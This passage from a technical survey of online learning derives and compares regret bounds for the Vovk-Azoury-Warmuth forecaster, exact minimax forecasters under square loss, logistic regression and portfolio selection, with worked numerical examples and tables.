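Σ_t [y_t² p_t/(1 + p_t) − p_t ŷ_t²]

To get a bound, drop the negative terms and replace y_t² by B². Because p/(1 + p) ≤ log(1 + p) and 1 + p_t = det A_t/det A_{t−1}, the sum is at most B² log(det A_n/λ^d). The bound on the determinant then gives, for every f,

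regret against f ≤ λ|f|² + dB² log(1 + nX²/(λd))

*Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem* (Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar proof with a sharper form of the bound, B² Σ_k log(1 + λ_k/λ), where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of Σ x_t x_t'. If all the inputs lie on one line, only one eigenvalue is positive, so the bound is the same as for a one-variable problem, whatever the value of d.

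The calculation works without clipping, so the forecaster does not need B or n as inputs. A user who knows B can still clip the prediction to [-B, B], which never increases the loss.

Rakhlin and Sridharan publish the bound with 4dB² in place of dB². The extra factor comes from replacing y_t − μ_t with random signs of size 2B, as in the bound of 8B² log N for experts. The direct calculation doesn't use random signs, so c = 1 is enough.

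The paper's printed bound has two smaller errors. It halves the penalty, although the paper's definition of regret implies the full λ|f|². It also uses log(n/(λd)), without the 1, which makes the bound fail in very short games. For d = n = λ = 1 this logarithm is zero, but an input of 1 followed by an outcome of ±B can force a penalised regret of B²/2.

### Why the current input matters

The forecaster is ordinary ridge regression with the prediction divided by 1 + p_t, which pulls it towards zero when the input is unfamiliar. This is the same as fitting ridge regression to the past data plus one invented point, the current input with outcome 0. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes it as "hallucinating a label of 0". Zero is the midpoint between the outcomes +B and −B that the two-point formula balances.

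The forecaster is improper because its weights A_t⁻¹b_{t−1} depend on the input. As an input grows longer in a fixed direction, the forecaster's prediction eventually shrinks toward zero, whereas a linear prediction grows without limit.

For ordinary ridge regression, the same algebra gives a penalised regret of

Σ_t (m_t − y_t)² p_t/(1 + p_t)

The ridge forecaster's own loss replaces y_t², and that loss can be huge. For example, let d = λ = B = 1, and let the input be 0.01 and the outcome +1 for 10,000 rounds. The next input is 1, with outcome −1. Ridge regression predicts 50 and loses 2,601 in that round, and its penalised regret is about 867. If the game is longer and the early inputs are correspondingly smaller, this regret grows in proportion to n, even though no input exceeds 1.

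The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster also makes a poor prediction in that round, about 33. But its total loss is about 555 below the smallest penalised loss of any linear function, because fitting the first 10,000 rounds requires large weights, which predict badly in the last round.

Clipping the ridge prediction to [-B, B] fixes most of this problem. Each (m_t − y_t)² is then effectively at most 4B², which gives a bound of λ|f|² + 4dB² log(1 + nX²/(λd)). A user who knows B can therefore use ordinary ridge regression with clipping, although the main term of the guarantee is four times as large. Gaillard and colleagues also compare the two regularising terms and conclude that the penalty λ|f|² is "not so useful", while the term (f·x_t)² for the current input is crucial.

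### Infinitely many experts with Gaussian weights

Exponential weights leads to the same forecaster. Give each vector f a starting weight proportional to exp(−ηλ|f|²), which is a Gaussian density, and replace the sum over experts with an integral. The exponent stays quadratic in f after every round, so the integral has a closed form:

(1/η) log ∫ π(f) exp(−ηL_f) df = b_t'A_t⁻¹b_t − Σ_{s≤t} y_s² − (1/(2η)) log(det A_t/λ^d)

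where π is the starting density and L_f the past loss of f. The admissibility proof for a finite list carries over, since it never required the experts' own predictions to lie in [-B, B]. It allows η up to 1/(2B²), and at that value the coefficient 1/(2η) is exactly B². The potential is then the quadratic relaxation with c = 1, apart from an added constant. The log-determinant measures how little of the starting weight lies near the best f. It plays the part that log N plays for a finite list.

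After t − 1 rounds, the weights form a Gaussian with mean A_{t−1}⁻¹b_{t−1} and covariance B²A_{t−1}⁻¹. The weighted average of the experts' predictions is therefore the ridge prediction m_t, while the two-point formula gives ŷ_t. If m_t is clipped, the bounds for these two predictions differ by a factor of four, as they do for a finite list of experts.

The weights are the Bayesian posterior for a model in which each outcome is f·x_t plus Gaussian noise of variance B². The regret bound holds even if this model is false. More generally, exponential weights extends Bayesian prediction from logarithmic loss to any mixable loss, as Mayo, Hadiji and van Erven (2022) recall in *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses*.

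### Updating the inverse

A Gaussian in d dimensions is determined by its mean and covariance, so about d² numbers represent all the experts at once. Inverting A_t afresh would take time of order d³, but the Sherman-Morrison formula updates the old inverse in order d². Write P for the stored inverse, which starts at I/λ, and b for the stored vector, which starts at zero. In each round the forecaster does the following:

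1. It receives x and computes v = Px and p = x·v.
2. It predicts ŷ = (v·b)/(1 + p).
3. It replaces P with P − vv'/(1 + p).
4. It receives y and adds yx to b.

Take d = 2 and λ = 1, with first input (1, 0) and first outcome 1. The first prediction is 0, and afterwards P is diagonal with entries 1/2 and 1, and b = (1, 0). If the next input is (1, 1), then v = (1/2, 1) and p = 3/2, so the forecaster predicts 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Ordinary ridge regression would predict 0.5. The new P has first row (0.4, −0.2) and second row (−0.2, 0.6), which is the inverse of A_2.

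The matrix depends only on the inputs, so a forecaster can use the same matrix for several outcomes. *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses this version to predict vectors, keeping one matrix and a separate b for each coordinate. The computing resources needed, of order d², are modest for hundreds of variables, but for 100,000 variables the matrix has 10 billion entries and less demanding approximations become necessary.

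### Ten variables again

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and X = B = λ = 1, the logarithmic term is 10 log 1,001, or about 69, so the regret against f is at most about 69 + |f|². With the published constant, the same term would be about 276. Each round takes a few hundred multiplications, so a laptop can finish all 10,000 rounds in well under a second.

In the earlier example with a grid over ten weights, |f|² ≤ 10 and X² = 1/10. With λ = 1, the bound is 10 + 10 log 101, or about 56. Exponential weights on the grid has a bound of about 186 and is much slower.

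The choice of λ matters when the best weights are large. If |f| = 10 and X = B = 1, the bound is 169 with λ = 1 but only 102 with λ = 0.1. The best λ is close to dB²/|f|², which the user rarely knows. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026), which uses the forecaster as a subroutine, takes a bound S on |f| as input and sets λ = 1/S². The penalty λ|f|² is then at most 1, and S appears in the rest of the bound only inside the logarithm.

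### Lower bounds

No forecaster can improve on the leading term dB² log n. Vovk proved in 2001 that, for every ε > 0, the worst-case regret is at least (d − ε)B² log n minus a constant that depends on ε. Gaillard and colleagues sharpened this to

dB² (log n − 3 − log d − log log n)

for n ≥ 8, even if the forecaster sees all the inputs before the game starts.

The construction reduces prediction to estimating the biases of d coins, one for each coordinate. Each input has a 1 in one randomly chosen coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and that coordinate's coin decides whether the outcome is +B or −B. The coins have slightly different unknown biases. By round t the forecaster has seen each coin flipped about t/d times, so its squared error in estimating a mean outcome is at least about B²d/t. Over n rounds, these errors add up to at least about dB² log n.

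Vovk's proof derives the best possible strategy against random coins. Gaillard and colleagues instead use the van Trees inequality, which limits how accurate any estimator, biased or not, can be when the unknown parameter is random. The best linear predictor in this construction has weights between −B and B, so the penalty λ|f|² in the upper bound is at most λdB² and does not affect the leading term.

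For d = 10, n = 10,000 and B = 1, the lower bound is only about 17, because the subtracted terms are still large. The lower and upper bounds match only in growth rate, so a better forecaster may exist for games of ordinary length.

### Bounds for every linear function

The penalty λ|f|² makes the guarantee weak against functions with large weights. Peter Bartlett and colleagues asked in 2015 whether one bound could hold for all functions, however large their weights. Reducing λ is not ideal because removing the penalty's growth with n this way doubles the leading term to 2dB² log n. The best f in hindsight satisfies |f|² ≤ nB²/κ, where κ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of Σ x_t x_t', so λ must be about 1/n to keep the penalty from growing, and the logarithm then contains n² instead of n.

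If the forecaster knows all the inputs in advance, Gaillard and colleagues recover the constant 1 by replacing λ|f|² with λ Σ_t (f·x_t)². This penalises large predictions instead of large weights, so changing the inputs' units no longer changes the forecast. With λ = d/n, the regret against every linear function is at most dB² log(1 + n/d) + dB², or about 79 in the ten-variable example, however large the input vectors are. The forecaster needs only the matrix Σ x_t x_t' in advance, not the order of the inputs.

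When the inputs arrive one by one, Gaillard and colleagues set λ = 0 and use a pseudo-inverse where A_t has no inverse. The leading term is again dB² log n for any fixed sequence of bounded inputs, and there is no parameter to tune. But the remainder depends on the inputs and can be arbitrarily large if the first input in a new direction is tiny. They left open whether any forecaster could avoid this.

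*Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible for d = 1 but not for d ≥ 2. For one variable, the paper gives a forecaster with regret of order B² log n that restarts whenever an input is vastly larger than the current scale. A restart loses little because a coefficient suited to the large inputs gives predictions of almost zero on the earlier, much smaller ones. Within each scale, the forecaster therefore mixes the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth prediction with an expert that always predicts 0, and gives that expert nearly all the starting weight.

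With two or more variables, the opponent can always choose an input for which the current least-squares fit predicts zero, and make it much larger than the earlier inputs in that direction. The opponent then chooses the outcome by a coin toss. A small change in the weights fits the new outcome while barely changing the predictions for earlier inputs, so the forecaster, which can only guess, falls further behind the best linear function in hindsight. For any ε > 0, the opponent can force an expected regret of at least (1 − ε²)n when B = 1.

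| Inputs | Method | Regret against all linear functions |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Penalty on predictions | At most dB² log(1 + n/d) + dB² |
| Revealed one by one | λ = 1/n | 2dB² log n plus a remainder that depends on the inputs |
| Revealed one by one | λ = 0 | dB² log n plus a remainder that depends on the inputs |
| Revealed one by one, d = 1 | Restarts | Order B² log n |
| Revealed one by one, d ≥ 2 | Any | Order n in the worst case |

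The negative result requires extreme data. To force a regret of 0.9 per round, the construction multiplies a determinant by ten in every round, so after 100 rounds in two dimensions, the inputs must differ in length by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Rescaling them to have length at most 1 makes the early ones tiny but leaves their relative lengths unchanged.

Milder assumptions rule this out. If the inputs obey Chen and Yu's limit C on how concentrated their distributions can be, Chen and colleagues show that the forecaster with λ = 0 has regret of order √(dCn log n) with high probability. Apart from the logarithmic factor, this matches the dependence on n in Chen and Yu's minimax rate. Mayo and colleagues allow the bound to depend on the size of f, but only inside a logarithm. Their method learns the scales of f, the inputs and the outcomes during the game by combining forecasters with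 different settings. The bound depends on the ratio between the largest input and the first nonzero one only through a double logarithm, which is small for any numbers a computer can store.

### Drifting targets

All these guarantees compare the forecaster with one fixed linear function. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) shows that such a guarantee can mean little when the target changes over time. Suppose that the input is always 1 and the outcome is −1 for 5,000 rounds and +1 for the next 5,000. The forecaster soon predicts almost −1, but because its prediction follows the long-run average, it rises only slowly to 0 after the switch. Its total loss is about 10,000. Its ordinary regret is small because the best constant, 0, also loses 10,000, but a predictor that switched at the right moment would lose nothing.

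The remedy is to forget. Discounting multiplies the weight of all past data by a factor β < 1 in each round, so that

A_t = βA_{t−1} + x_t x_t' and b_t = βb_{t−1} + y_t x_t

and the prediction becomes ŷ_t = βx_t'A_t⁻¹b_{t−1}. The time per round is still of order d². Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, give a short proof that the regret against any changing sequence of linear functions is at most a penalty and a logarithmic term, as before, plus

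(β/(1 − β)) P + ((1 − β)/β) dnB²

P measures how much the comparison function drifts. Each time the function changes, P increases by the amount the change adds to the function's average loss on past data, where the average gives recent rounds the most weight.

In the switching example, P is about 4, and β = 0.98 makes each of the two terms about 200. The bound is slightly above 400, while the actual loss without discounting is 10,000. But if the outcomes had never switched, the same β would still add 200 to the bound, while the undiscounted forecaster's regret is at most about 10.

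The best β depends on P, which nobody knows in advance, so Jacobsen and Cutkosky run forecasters with several values of β and combine them as experts. If B is treated as a constant, this gives regret of order d log n + √(dnP), which matches their lower bound. *A hierarchical Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with discounting for online regression in RKHS* (2025) extends the approach to kernel regression, where the forecaster is linear in transformed inputs.

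## Computing the exact minimax forecaster for linear regression

The forecasters described so far replace the conditional value with an upper bound. In a few games with square loss, the conditional value has a formula that is fast to compute. The forecaster that uses this formula has the smallest possible worst-case regret, including the constants.

### Competing with the best constant

Takimoto and Warmuth (2000), in *The Minimax Strategy for Gaussian Density Estimation*, solved the game in which the forecaster competes with every constant and knows the number of rounds n. Again write S_t for the sum of the first t outcomes and Q_t for the sum of their squares. The best constant in hindsight is the average S_n/n, so

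V(h_n) = S_n²/n − Q_n

Suppose that the conditional value after round t has the form α_t S_t² − Q_t + γ_t. This is true after round n, with α_n = 1/n and γ_n = 0. The two-point formula then gives ŷ_t = α_t S_{t−1}, and

(ŷ_t − y_t)² + V(h_t) = (α_t + α_t²) S_{t−1}² − Q_{t−1} + α_t y_t² + γ_t

The terms in y_t S_{t−1} have cancelled. The current outcome now appears only in α_t y_t², which the opponent maximises by playing +B or −B. The result has the same form as before, so the value stays quadratic all the way back to the first round, with

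α_{t−1} = α_t + α_t²

and the minimax regret is V_n = B²(α_1 + ... + α_n).

This argument works only if the prediction never leaves [-B, B], because with clipping the form would no longer be quadratic. Here α_t is at most 1/t and S_{t−1} is at most (t − 1)B in size, so the prediction always stays in [-B, B] without clipping.

The forecaster shrinks the average of past outcomes towards zero, most strongly at the start. Takimoto and Warmuth show that α_t is close to 1/(t + log(n/t)), as if the forecaster had also seen about log(n/t) outcomes of zero. In a game of 10,000 rounds that starts with an outcome of +1, it predicts 0.11 in the second round, while the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with λ = 0 predicts 0.5.

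Running the forecaster requires n but not B. The same formulas hold when the outcomes are vectors of length at most B, and the regret does not depend on their dimension.

### Three rounds

With n = 3 and B = 1, the recursion gives α_3 = 1/3, α_2 = 4/9 and α_1 = 52/81, which sum to 115/81, or about 1.42. The forecaster predicts 0, then 4/9 of the first outcome, then 1/3 of the sum of the first two outcomes. The table compares its regret with that of the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster when every input is 1.

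| Outcomes, each +1 or −1 | Minimax forecaster | Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth, λ = 0 | Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.69 |
| Only the third differs | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| The first two differ | 1.42 | 1.58 | 1.11 |

The minimax forecaster has the same regret on all eight sequences. The forecaster with λ = 0 has lower regret on four of them but a higher maximum regret. Tuning λ removes most of the difference in maximum regret in such a short game, since λ = 0.21 gives a maximum of about 1.44.

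### Linear functions with known inputs

Takimoto and Warmuth listed linear regression as an open problem. Bartlett, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Minimax Fixed-Design Linear Regression*, solved it for a forecaster that knows all the inputs before the game starts, under conditions on the data. As before, let b_t = Σ_{s≤t} y_s x_s. The forecaster first computes a sequence of matrices, starting from the last round:

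P_n = (Σ_t x_t x_t')⁻¹ and P_{t−1} = P_t + P_t x_t x_t' P_t

with a pseudo-inverse if the sum has no inverse. It then predicts

ŷ_t = x_t'P_t b_{t−1}

The derivation is the same as for constants, with b_t'P_t b_t in place of α_t S_t². If every input is 1, P_t is α_t.

Malek (2017), in *Efficient Sequential Decision Making*, gives the inverse of P_t in a form that is easier to interpret:

P_t⁻¹ = Σ_{s≤t} x_s x_s' + Σ_{s>t} w_s x_s x_s', where w_s = x_s'P_s x_s/(1 + x_s'P_s x_s)

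The first sum is the matrix of the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with λ = 0. The second adds a penalty based on future inputs, each weighted by at most 1/2. In the three-round game, this penalty is equivalent to λ = 1/4 in the second round and λ = 0 in the third. For known inputs, Gaillard and colleagues instead use a variant of ridge regression whose penalty gives all its inputs the same weight throughout the game.

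The regret against the best linear function is exactly

Σ_t y_t² x_t'P_t x_t

for any inputs and outcomes. It does not depend on the signs of the outcomes, and multiplying all the inputs by the same number leaves it unchanged.

### When the linear forecaster is minimax

The formula for the regret always holds, but the forecaster is minimax only under further conditions. If the outcomes can be any numbers in [-B, B], the inputs must satisfy

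Σ_{s<t} |x_s'P_t x_t| ≤ 1 for every t

This condition keeps every prediction within [-B, B]. The minimax regret for these inputs is then B² Σ_t x_t'P_t x_t.

An unusually large input can violate the condition. Suppose that B = 1 and there are ten inputs, nine equal to 1 followed by one equal to 3. If the first nine outcomes are all +1, the formula predicts 27/18 = 1.5 in the last round, which the optimal forecaster clips to 1. More generally, if the formula gives a last prediction m with |m| > B, clipping replaces the term m² in the conditional value with 2B|m| − B². The value then has different formulas for different histories, and each earlier round can add more formulas.

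Malek says the condition seems restrictive. The only examples he knows are roughly orthonormal inputs, where the game is close to d separate games against constants.

The condition is weaker if the bound on the outcomes can vary between rounds. If |y_t| ≤ B_t, it is enough that B_t ≥ Σ_{s<t} |x_s'P_t x_t| B_s, so a round with a large input may need a larger B_t.

Bartlett and colleagues also consider outcomes that satisfy

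Σ_t y_t² x_t'P_t x_t ≤ R

for some number R. The forecaster is then minimax for any inputs, and it does not need to know R. To force a regret of R on any other forecaster, the opponent plays zero until the last round and then uses the whole allowance on one outcome, with the sign opposite to the prediction. This constraint is hard to justify in an application, because its weights come from the solution of the game and it allows one very large outcome.

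### Unknown inputs and an unknown horizon

Malek and Bartlett (2018), in *Horizon-Independent Minimax Linear Regression*, run the recursion forwards, so that the forecaster needs neither the future inputs nor n. In each round it computes

c = x_t'P_{t−1}x_t, u = (√(1 + 4c) − 1)/2 and P_t = P_{t−1} − P_{t−1}x_t x_t'P_{t−1}/(1 + u)²

which exactly reverses the backward step. The time per round and the memory are both of order d².

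The forecaster still needs the starting matrix P_0. The inverse of P_0, which we call G, is the sum of w_s x_s x_s' over the whole game, so it describes the total size of the inputs to come. If the inputs match G exactly, the forecaster makes the same predictions as one that knew the inputs in advance, and it is minimax under the same conditions as before.

If every input is 1, G is a single number, about 0.95 for three rounds and 7.2 for 10,000, and knowing it is equivalent to knowing the number of rounds, n. A NeurIPS reviewer found G hard to interpret and suggested relating it to n and an average covariance matrix.

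When the match need not be exact, Malek and Bartlett add constraints on the opponent:

- The inputs so far must fit within the budget. Formally, P_t⁻¹ − Σ_{s≤t} x_s x_s' may not have a negative eigenvalue.
- The inputs must satisfy a condition like the one above, so that no prediction needs clipping.
- The sum of B_t² x_t'P_t x_t may not exceed a number γ_0, and the opponent must never gain by ending the game early.

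Without the first constraint, the opponent can choose a huge input and an outcome that the current least-squares fit predicts exactly. The total loss of the best linear function then doesn't increase, while the forecaster incurs a large loss because it shrinks its prediction.

The first two constraints alone do not limit the regret. Rescaling the inputs leaves the regret unchanged, so the opponent can keep an arbitrarily long game within any G by making the inputs small enough. Malek and Bartlett therefore need γ_0, and they prove that the minimax regret under all the constraints is exactly γ_0. They admit that this "may seem artificial at first", since it amounts to assuming a bound on the regret, but note that the forecaster does not need to know γ_0.

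The guarantee is for the worst case that the constraints allow, so the forecaster can do badly in a shorter game. Suppose that B = 1, every input is 1, and G is set for 10,000 rounds, but the game ends after 100 outcomes of +1. The regret is about 7.1. A forecaster designed for 100 rounds could guarantee about 3.5, and the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with λ = 0, which doesn't require the number of rounds in advance, guarantees about 4.9.

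### Other games with exact solutions

The same recursion for α_t solves games in which the forecaster predicts a vector. *Efficient Minimax Strategies for Square Loss Games* (Koolen, Malek and Bartlett, 2014) studies two of them. In the Brier game, which comes from meteorology, the forecaster assigns probabilities to K possible events, such as dry weather, rain and snow. Its loss is the squared distance between its forecast and the vector with a 1 for the event that happened and zeros elsewhere. In the ball game, the outcomes are vectors of length at most 1.

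In both games, a matrix can weight some errors more heavily than others. The value stays quadratic in the ball game for any such matrix. In the Brier game, it stays quadratic if the matrix satisfies an alignment condition, which every symmetric positive definite 2-by-2 matrix does. After some preparation, each round takes time of order K², where K is the dimension in the ball game. The forecaster must know n in both games.

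Malek's thesis extends the result for ordinary squared distance to any closed and bounded set of outcomes. Let c be the centre and ρ the radius of the smallest ball that contains the set. The minimax forecaster predicts

c + α_t Σ_{s<t} (y_s − c)

and its regret is ρ²(α_1 + ... + α_n). For the interval [-B, B], ρ is B. In the Brier game ρ² is 1 − 1/K, so with three kinds of weather and 10,000 days the minimax regret is about 4.9. Such results are rare. Koolen and colleagues list only a handful of other games with a minimax strategy that a computer can run, and they note that the ball-game argument fails for some other shapes. If the outcomes lie in an ℓ1 ball (vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most 1), the value is quadratic only when all errors have the same cost.

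Some games with linear loss also have exact solutions. One is the game used to introduce the relaxation recipe, where the vectors have length at most 1. The bound of √n is the exact minimax regret for this game in three or more dimensions. In every round, the opponent can choose a unit vector perpendicular to both the forecaster's vector and the sum of its own earlier vectors. The forecaster's total loss is then zero, while the best fixed vector has a loss of −√n.

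*Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Unconstrained Linear Optimization* (2013) removes the limit on the forecaster's vectors and adds a penalty of (σ/2)|w|² to the loss of the comparison vector w. Gradient descent with a constant step size is then exactly minimax because, as with square loss, the terms that link the past to the current round cancel. When the opponent plays unit vectors, the penalised regret is n/(2σ). *Unconstrained Online Linear Learning in Hilbert Spaces* (2014) computes the exact value for two broader families of benchmarks that depend only on the length of the sum of the opponent's vectors, again for known n.

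### How much the exact solution gains

The minimax forecaster and the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster both take order d² time per round. With known inputs, the minimax forecaster also needs one matrix inversion and a backward pass before the game starts. The table gives their worst-case regret for B = 1. In the last row, the inputs cycle through the ten coordinate directions, so the game splits into ten separate games against constants, each with 1,000 rounds.

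| Inputs | Rounds | Minimax forecaster | Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Always 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Always 1 | 10,000 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Ten coordinate directions in turn | 10,000 | 54 | 72 |

For constants, Takimoto and Warmuth prove that the minimax regret is B²(log n − log log n) plus a term that vanishes as n grows. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster has worst-case regret of at least B² log n minus a constant for every λ, even if λ is chosen knowing n. The minimax forecaster therefore gains about B² log log n. Over 10,000 rounds this is about 2.2B² in total, or 0.0002B² per round, which is too little to matter in most applications. The gain could matter more in short games with many variables, where Malek points out that constants in the regret can make a significant difference.

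However, the minimax forecaster must know the inputs, or at least n or G. Takimoto and Warmuth conjecture that this knowledge is essential, and that a forecaster that doesn't know n must have regret of at least B² log n minus a constant. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with λ = 0 predicts as the minimax forecaster would if the current round were the last, which adds little regret under square loss. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) gives examples with two experts and with linear loss where treating each round as the last does not work.

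A general bound for the minimax forecaster has also been harder to prove. Gaillard and colleagues note that the best closed-form bound was of order 2dB² log n, twice the leading term for their variant of ridge regression. When the inputs satisfy the condition for optimality, the minimax forecaster must do at least as well as this variant in the worst case, so the extra factor of two is an artifact of the proof. For other inputs, the variant has the better guarantee.

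For ten variables and 10,000 rounds, the last row of the table raises the lower bound to 54, from about 17 for the general bound in the previous section. The upper bound with known inputs was about 79, so no forecaster can improve on it by more than about a third.

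## Regret and running time in logistic regression and portfolio selection

With square loss, exponential weights over all linear functions reduces to a Gaussian integral, so a forecaster can run fast and achieve near-optimal regret using one d-by-d matrix. Exponential weights still keeps regret to order d log n under logarithmic loss, but the integral no longer has a closed form, and the faster methods have weaker regret guarantees.

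### Proper forecasters for logistic regression

In online logistic regression, each outcome is +1 or −1, such as whether or not a user clicks on an advertisement. The forecaster announces a probability for each outcome and loses minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that occurs. Its rivals are linear functions whose scores z = f·x become probabilities of +1 through the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score z therefore costs log(1 + e^(−yz)) when the outcome is y. The inputs have length at most 1, and S is the largest length allowed for f. (The letter B is not needed here, because the outcomes are always ±1.)

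Online gradient descent, a proper method, has regret of at most S√n and takes time of order d per round. The online Newton step tries to do better by using the curvature of the loss. If w_t is the current weight vector and g_t the gradient of the loss there, it replaces the loss of round t with

loss at w_t + g_t·(w − w_t) + (β/2)(g_t·(w − w_t))²

One common version chooses the next weights to minimise the sum of these quadratics plus a small penalty. As in linear regression, a d-by-d matrix summarises the past rounds, and the same determinant argument bounds the regret by about (d/β) log n.

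The argument requires each quadratic to lie below the true loss at the best function in hindsight, which limits β. Logistic loss is almost a straight line where the forecaster is confidently wrong. At a score of −S with outcome +1, its slope is about −1 but its second derivative is about e^(−S). So β must be of order e^(−S), and the regret bound becomes d e^S log n. For d = S = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 2 million, but a forecaster that always predicted a probability of 1/2 would lose only 6,931 in total.

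Elad Hazan, Tomer Koren and Kfir Levy proved in 2014 that no proper forecaster can avoid this problem. Their lower bound on regret, reported in *Logistic Regression*, is of order √n once S is at least a constant times log n. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi, 2020) gives the one-variable version of the bound, S^(2/3) n^(1/3) for n up to order e^S. A proper forecaster with logarithmic regret must therefore have a constant exponential in S. According to *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023), the construction relies on outcomes that do not follow any logistic model.

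### Why averaging probabilities escapes the lower bound

The improper forecaster in *Logistic Regression* starts by spreading its weight evenly over all f of length at most S. After each round it multiplies the weight of f by the probability that f gave to the outcome, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the probabilities. This is exponential weights with η = 1. Since e^(−loss) is the probability of the outcome, the forecaster's loss in each round equals the drop in the logarithm of the total weight. This calculation does not use the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights, so e^S does not appear.

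A short volume argument bounds the regret. Shrink the ball of weight vectors by a factor ε towards the best one, f*. The smaller ball contains a fraction ε^d of the starting weight, and its members lie within 2Sε of f*. The slope of the loss is at most 1, so each of them loses at most 2Sεn more than f* over the game. The regret is then at most d log(1/ε) + 2Sεn, and choosing ε = d/(2Sn) gives

regret ≤ d + d log(2Sn/d)

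or about 109 for d = S = 10 and n = 10,000. Some dependence on S is unavoidable. When S is at least of order √d log n, *Logistic Regression* proves that every forecaster, proper or not, has regret of order d log(S/(√d log n)) on some sequence.

For any single input, some f in the class gives the same probability as the average, because the average lies between the most extreme probabilities in the class. But no single f matches the average at every input. With one variable and equal weight on f = 0 and f = 10, the average probability at x = 1 is 0.75, which corresponds to a score of 1.10. At x = 0.1 the average probability is 0.62, a score of 0.47, whereas a linear function with a score of 1.10 at x = 1 would have a score of 0.11. A proper forecaster has to choose one f before it receives the input, so it cannot match the average at both inputs.

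### Computing the average

Every round multiplies the weights by another sigmoid, and a product of sigmoids is not a Gaussian, so the forecaster has to estimate the average by sampling. It uses a random walk that spends more time where the weight is high. The 2018 method takes polynomial time, but Jézéquel and colleagues give the total as S⁶n¹²(Sn + d)¹², and later authors give a higher figure. With d = S = 10 and 100 rounds, the formula comes to about 10^66 steps.

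Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, reduce the total running time to about S³n⁵ for fixed d, with regret of the same order. They replace the uniform starting weights with a Gaussian of standard deviation S, so the random walk has no boundary and faster samplers apply. In each round, their method moves the old samples gradually towards the new weights, averages about n³ of them, and mixes the result with a tiny weight on probability 1/2 so that no outcome has probability zero.

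This is still far from practical, since with S = 10 and n = 10,000, a computer performing a billion steps per second would take about 3 million years. In experiments on the first 2,000 examples of three standard datasets, using a fixed number of random walks per round gave good predictions and took total time of order n², but the regret guarantee does not cover this shortcut.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also give a regret bound that does not depend on S, for data where some linear function separates the two outcomes with margin γ. If S is large enough, the regret is at most (d − 1) log(2/γ) plus a term of order log d. Their running time still grows with S.

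### A cheaper improper forecaster

Jézéquel and colleagues avoid the integral by adapting the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster, which adds the current input to its data with an invented outcome of 0. Their method, AIOLI, adds the current input twice, once with outcome +1 and once with −1, each with its logistic loss. It replaces each past loss with a quadratic, as the online Newton step does, but gives each quadratic its own curvature, e^(yŷ)/(1 + S), where ŷ is the score the forecaster gave and y is the outcome. The curvature is tiny only when the score was large and had the wrong sign.

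The invented outcomes protect the forecaster in those rounds. If the past data favour a very negative score, the invented +1 incurs the larger loss, which pulls the score back towards zero. If the real outcome is then +1, the forecaster has in effect already included it in the fit. This replaces the factor e^S in the regret bound with 1 + S.

| Method | Type | Regret | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
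| Online gradient descent | Proper | S√n | d |
| Online Newton step | Proper | d e^S log n | d³ |
| Mixture, even starting weights | Improper | d log(Sn) | S¹⁸n³⁶ for fixed d |
| Mixture, Gaussian starting weights | Improper | d log(Sn) | S³n⁴ for fixed d |
| AIOLI | Improper | dS log(Sn) | d² + S² log n |

The table omits constants, and it also omits logarithmic factors from the sampling times. The figure for the even mixture follows the count by Di Gennaro and colleagues.

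AIOLI's advantage over gradient descent grows with the number of rounds. For d = S = 10 and 10,000 rounds, its proved regret bound is about 775, against 1,000 for gradient descent. With a million rounds, the bounds are about 1,280 and 10,000, while the Gaussian mixture's is 155. No known algorithm yet combines the mixture's regret with a speed like AIOLI's. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (November 2026) lists the mixture as the recent advance. It also lists as an open question whether randomly drawn inputs allow a logarithmic bound with no limit on S. For arbitrary inputs, the lower bound that grows with log S rules this out.

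### Choosing a portfolio

In online portfolio selection, an investor divides all their wealth among d assets at the start of each round. If w lists the fractions invested in each asset and x lists the factors by which the prices change, the wealth is multiplied by w·x. The loss in each round is −log(w·x), so if the initial wealth is 1, the total loss is minus the logarithm of the final wealth. Thomas Cover, who introduced the problem in 1991, compared the investor with the best constant rebalanced portfolio, which restores the same fractions in every round. A regret of R means the investor ends with e^(−R) times the wealth of that portfolio.

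Such a portfolio can do better than every asset in it, as Cover (1996) explains in *Universal Portfolios*. Suppose one asset is cash and the other is a stock that doubles one day and halves the next. After 100 days, each asset is worth what it was at the start. An even split gains 50% and then loses 25%, so it grows by a factor of 1.125 every two days and ends with 361 times the initial wealth.

In portfolio selection, the investor sees no input before choosing, and a weighted average of portfolios is itself a portfolio. Averaging is therefore proper, so the lower bound for proper logistic regression has no equivalent here, and the only obstacle is running time.

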